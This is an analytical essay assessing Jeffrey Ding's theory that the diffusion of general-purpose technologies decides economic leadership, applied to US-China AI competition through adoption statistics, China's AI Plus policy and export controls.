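In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Kang thinks population and culture mattered more than computers in Japan's failure to match the American economy. Japan had a smaller population, so by his count it would have needed three times American income per head. That overstates the American population of the 1990s, and twice would have been closer. By culture he means a comfortable society whose governments avoided reform. Japan's economy grew by only 0.97 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019. Kang calculates that it would have reached about $11 trillion instead of $6.2 trillion if it had grown by 3 per cent a year.

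China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the size of the American economy with a quarter of American income per head. Kang therefore considers China a far more serious challenger than Japan ever was.

Ding replies that population is a poor measure of power, because a state with many people must also spend heavily on welfare and domestic security. Every country in his historical cases ranked among the top six powers on a measure that combines total GDP with GDP per head, like the political scientist Michael Beckley's. China's GDP is now about 65 per cent of America's, below Japan's peak of 71 per cent, so Ding concludes that China has further to go than Japan had.

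That peak of 71 per cent does not fit his other figure for Japan, an income per head of 85 per cent of the American level. With half the population, Japan's economy would then have been only about 43 per cent as large as America's. The 71 per cent figure uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was very strong. The choice of exchange rate also matters for China, because its economy is already larger than America's when adjusted for its lower prices, and so passes Kang's threshold on that measure.

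Ding can still say that this isn't economic leadership, because China remains far behind on productivity. Kang's best point is that Ding's own book attributes 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to total factor productivity, which suggests that China was learning to use technology much better. Ding's reply doesn't address that figure. The likely answer is that a poor country can gain a lot by adopting methods that richer countries already use, and Ding limits his theory to great powers at the technological frontier.

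### Beyond the great powers

Ding's three cases include more than three comparisons because he also examines why France, the Netherlands and Germany did not take the lead. Even so, there are few countries and many possible causes. The book adds a statistical chapter on software engineering skills and computerisation. Wei and Solingen describe it as a test of whether the theory applies to a wider range of countries, and Ding likewise presents this part of his research as an attempt to find out how far the theory extends beyond the great powers.

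The chapter's comparison would support Ding's account of GPT skill infrastructure if countries that train more software engineers also use computers more widely. But rich countries tend to do both, so the comparison has to separate the effect of training from that of wealth. It also has to account for reverse causation, since widespread computer use may lead universities to train more engineers.

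A wider sample also extends the theory to cases about which Ding had earlier been cautious. In his thesis, he warned that the institutions that help a country catch up may differ from those that help it forge ahead, and cited research in which higher education did more for growth in countries near the technological frontier. A link between skills and computer use across many countries would make his mechanism more believable, but it could not show that wider computer use changes which great power leads, because the leading power did not change in the computer age.

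## What the theory says about the United States, China and AI

Near the end of his book, Ding applies the theory to AI and judges that the United States is better placed than China to build the skills AI requires, though he admits that technological forecasts are speculative. He has kept this view since 2024 while becoming more critical of American policy.

Ding distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce advances, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread and use them. The two usually go together, as he told a Senate committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023). Ding says a country has a diffusion deficit if it is much better at producing advances than at spreading them. He thinks such a deficit led observers to overrate Soviet technology after the Second World War, and that observers now make the same mistake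 about China.

### The age of Ding's evidence

To measure the deficit, Ding sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by the World Intellectual Property Organization, into innovation and diffusion. For example, he counted research spending by a country's top three firms as innovation, and links between businesses and universities as diffusion. On average, China came close to the United States on the innovation indicators but was well behind on the diffusion indicators. The table shows these averages beside his other main indicators.

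| Indicator | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average world rank, innovation indicators | 2020 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Average world rank, diffusion indicators | 2020 | 26.9 | 47.2 |
| World rank for access to and use of information technology | 2017 | 16 | 83 |
| Firms using cloud computing | 2018 | Over 85% | Less than half the US rate |
| AI papers written jointly by universities and companies | 2015–2019 | Most in the world | Less than half the US number |
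| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference | 2020–2021 | 159 | 29 |

All these figures predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and some of the conditions behind them have changed. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports that 80.1 per cent of people in China used the internet by the end of 2025, so lack of basic access explains less than it once did. In a June 2026 interview with UBS, Ding said that China still trails well behind in cloud computing and in digitising business records. He may be right, but he gave no newer figures, and the published ones are too old to confirm it.

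Another weakness of the university count is that publishing at a leading conference is a sign of elite research, whereas Ding's theory depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers. He told UBS that such an engineer can adapt an open-source model to an industry's data and show how a company might use it. Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap* comes closer to measuring this wider workforce. It reports that China has less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States and cites a Chinese ministry's estimate that the country lacks 5 million AI workers. But a shortage can also mean that many firms want to use AI.

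One of Ding's claims is clearly out of date. In 2023, he and two co-authors wrote that Chinese language models trailed their international competitors by years rather than months. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. This shorter gap makes Ding's forecast less certain but supports his assumption that rivals can soon obtain the same technology.

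### Counting Chinese users

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 16.3 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 in China and 28.3 per cent in the United States used generative AI in the second half of 2025. China's official survey, reported by Xinhua, found 602 million users in December 2025, or 42.8 per cent of the population.

Including children and the elderly should lower the Chinese survey's percentage, so the difference in age range cannot explain this gap. Microsoft's method is the more likely cause. Its estimates draw on data from more than a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft then adjusts for other devices, but this adjustment can easily miss people who use AI only on their phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative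 AI* (2026) also warns that the data cover parts of China poorly.

A third count suggests that Microsoft's figure is much too low. The research firm QuestMobile found that Chinese AI apps had 499 million monthly users in May 2026, up 85.4 per cent from a year earlier, according to TechNode's *China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). That implies about 270 million users in May 2025, while Microsoft's rate implies only about 160 million users of working age several months later.

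None of this shows that China is ahead. The official survey covers only China and uses a different method from Microsoft's, so its 42.8 per cent is not directly comparable with Microsoft's 28.3 per cent for the United States. Microsoft's figure for the United States has since risen to 31.3 per cent in its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). It rose again to 33.0 per cent in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest figures.

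The United States still ranked only 21st, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1 per cent. Microsoft concludes that leading in invention does not by itself bring wide use, as Ding argues. But the ranking is some evidence against his belief that the United States is unusually good at spreading technology. His best answer is that most of the countries above it are small, and that using a chatbot does not yet count as diffusion in his sense.

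### From users to firms

Users in QuestMobile's data opened their AI apps about three times a day, for about two minutes each time. Such regular use may still have little effect on an economy, just as the first electric motors had little effect while factory owners kept the old shafts and belts.

Ding suggests two better signs that firms are changing how they work. One is hiring, for example when an industry that has not employed machine-learning engineers starts advertising for them. The other is how much firms in each industry use tokens, the small units of data that a model reads and writes. He would ignore surveys in which 90 per cent of businesses report using AI, because respondents exaggerate and interpret the question in different ways.

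Ding told UBS that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for language models. The Wire China (2026) also attributes low Chinese adoption to weak demand rather than a lack of good models. *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) points to weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices, which reinforce one another across the wider economy. But subscriptions don't measure Chinese use well. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and adapt them, and a factory running its own copy may pay the developer nothing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics and robots.

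The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) accepts Ding's premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It suggests that China may be years ahead in using AI, citing factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* puts the United States ahead in software and AI agents and China ahead in physical uses such as robots. Stimson's examples do not show how much more those ports and factories produce, so they cannot settle which country is ahead. But they make it harder to treat China's weakness in office software as a general weakness in diffusion.

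The clearest evidence that AI is changing work comes from software development. On GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing service, AI agents were involved in 83,000 proposed code changes in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. These are worldwide totals for one industry. Applying Ding's theory requires evidence of similar changes in many industries and a comparison between countries.

### China's AI Plus policy

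Ding wrote in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that the Chinese government shared the American preoccupation with invention. Its national plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Beijing has since given diffusion much more weight. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into the whole economy. Scott Singer writes in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the plan covers six critical sectors and aims to complete an AI-powered industrial revolution within a decade. Kyle Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.

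China has good reason to want faster diffusion. Ding cites estimates that its total factor productivity grew by 2.8 per cent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis, but by 0.7 per cent a year in the decade after. Kang relied on the rapid gains before 2008 to argue that China could catch up, but those gains have not continued.

Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, who study China's political economy at Harvard, call the new approach "diffusion-forward" in an April 2026 paper. Chen explains how it works in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen, co-author of “China’s Diffusion-Forward AI Strategy”*. The central government sets goals that local governments must pursue. State-backed investors fund firms that apply AI, and large manufacturers agree to try their products. In December 2025 eight ministries issued targets for individual production processes in industries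 from shipbuilding to textiles. Several humanoid robot makers have already produced more than 1,000 units and won contracts with manufacturers such as the carmaker BYD.

Chen and Rithmire give government orders and capital the role that Ding gives to engineers. If China spreads AI widely with a smaller supply of engineers, Ding could be right that diffusion decides economic leadership but wrong about what causes diffusion. The robots are not yet evidence that this is happening. Chen says they still lack the dexterity of a human hand, and that models trained on text cannot judge distances and moving objects well enough for a busy factory. He thinks solving these problems could take five to ten years.

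The policy also resembles a leading-sector strategy. China is backing robot makers much as it backed electric cars and solar panels, and Chen thinks this may again lead to too much capacity and a surge of exports. Under Ding's theory, the policy would succeed only if the industries that buy the robots become more productive.

Singer adds that local governments are short of money and may waste what they have by competing to build the same things. If the plan succeeds, it could eliminate jobs for graduates faster than the government can respond. Chen and Rithmire find that AI Plus barely addresses job losses, although Singer notes that the plan calls for assessments of employment risks. Chen says local officials have little reason to worry about migrant workers, who usually lack the local registration that gives access to public services. Drezner found this kind of politics missing from Ding's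 theory. Ignoring people who lose their jobs may speed diffusion at first but provoke resistance later.

### Advice for Washington

Ding wants the American government to spend less of its effort on frontier research and more on ordinary users. In his Senate testimony, he recommended support for community colleges, and for technology centres and field advisers to help small businesses adopt AI. He also wanted Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it from 1972 to 1995, to provide more balanced comparisons with China. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he called for a national strategy for a "diffusion marathon".

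Ding considers foreign students part of the skill infrastructure. The United States drew on software engineers from around the world when it competed with Japan, and he told UBS that limits on foreign students and cuts to higher education now worry him most. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, he called turning away Chinese students self-destructive. He gives the Trump administration some credit for recognising slow adoption as a bottleneck. But he told the *South China Morning Post* in January 2026 that the administration had done far more harm than good to American diffusion (Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA*, 2026, reproduces part of the interview). Even so, he told UBS that the United States has "a much larger margin to fail" than China.

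Ding also thinks American policymakers worry too much about advances leaking to China. This view follows from his theory, but it applies mainly to economic growth. In his Senate testimony, he allowed that invention may deserve priority when the goal is military power or control over supply chains. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, identify at least five separate AI races between the two countries, and bringing AI into the economy is only one of them.

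Limits on chip exports are a harder case for Ding's theory than leaks of ideas. A country needs advanced chips to run AI for millions of users as well as to develop new models, so these controls can slow diffusion directly. The Wire China reports that the United States has three quarters of the world's computing capacity. This makes it harder to assume, as Ding does, that the leading countries have roughly equal access to a general-purpose technology. Chen agrees that the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories, but argues that they also pushed China to develop its own supply. Domestic firms had less than 10 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before the 2022 controls and nearly 50 per cent three years later.

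Technology also flows from China to the United States. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. The chairs proposed barring the models from federal contract work (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, *The Record*). On Ding's theory, an American company that becomes more productive with a Chinese model strengthens the American economy. The chairs' concern is security, which the theory does not cover.

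Wei and Solingen ask whether dependence on foreign platforms could later hold back diffusion. The danger is smaller with open-weight models than with online services, because a company can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer stops releasing new ones.

### Whether fast-moving AI breaks the pattern

Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI differs from earlier GPTs because it replaces workers so quickly that it drives its own diffusion. Ding does not address this question in his reply, though it threatens the theory more than any dispute over user numbers. An AI system that can do engineering might both produce the inventions each industry needs and do the work of the engineers whose scarcity slowed the diffusion of earlier GPTs.

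If AI halved the cost of adaptation in the earlier example of the engine maker, the mills and the mines, each industry acting alone would go from level 2 to about 4.7, and the engine maker would go from level 1 to about 2.3.

The example doesn't show which country would benefit. If firms everywhere can rent the same AI, adaptation becomes easier everywhere, and a large supply of human engineers becomes less of an advantage. Computing power and managers' willingness to reorganise might then matter more. The outcome could be very different if one country kept its best system to itself and used it to build an even better one.

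In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that AI that automates AI research could give one state a decisive advantage, and that rivals would threaten to sabotage such a project to prevent this. Like leading-sector theory, their argument emphasizes an early monopoly on a new technology, but the monopoly they describe would be far more powerful. Ding rejects this view, which he calls an "innovation sprint".

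Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI will take decades, however quickly the methods improve, because people and organisations change slowly. Chen similarly thinks that even AGI would not spread by itself. He points out that Tesla still needed years of work on factories and suppliers despite its advanced self-driving system. Ding now studies how safety fears held back nuclear power, and thinks a single serious AI failure could also set adoption back by years.

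AI's abilities have grown faster than its measured effect on the economy. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. A month later the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that data-centre construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent. Much of AI's visible effect on the economy had therefore come from building its infrastructure.

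This fits the expectation of slow adoption, but it is weak evidence against faster change because the strongest systems are very new. The mathematical results also do not show that other work will change quickly, because a mathematician can use a proof without rebuilding a factory or retraining its staff.

Software is a better test, because AI can already do much of the work and firms can quickly put the results to use. Microsoft reports that the number of software developers in the United States rose 8.5 per cent in 2025, to about 2.2 million, and in March 2026 was still about 4 per cent higher than a year earlier. By then AI had not reduced overall demand for human developers, though more capable agents have appeared since.

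If AI raised productivity within five years and the country that used it most widely took the lead, Ding would have been wrong about how long the effects take, but still right that widespread use determines which country leads. His theory would fail if a country pulled ahead and stayed there after only a brief lead in the best models, without using AI widely.
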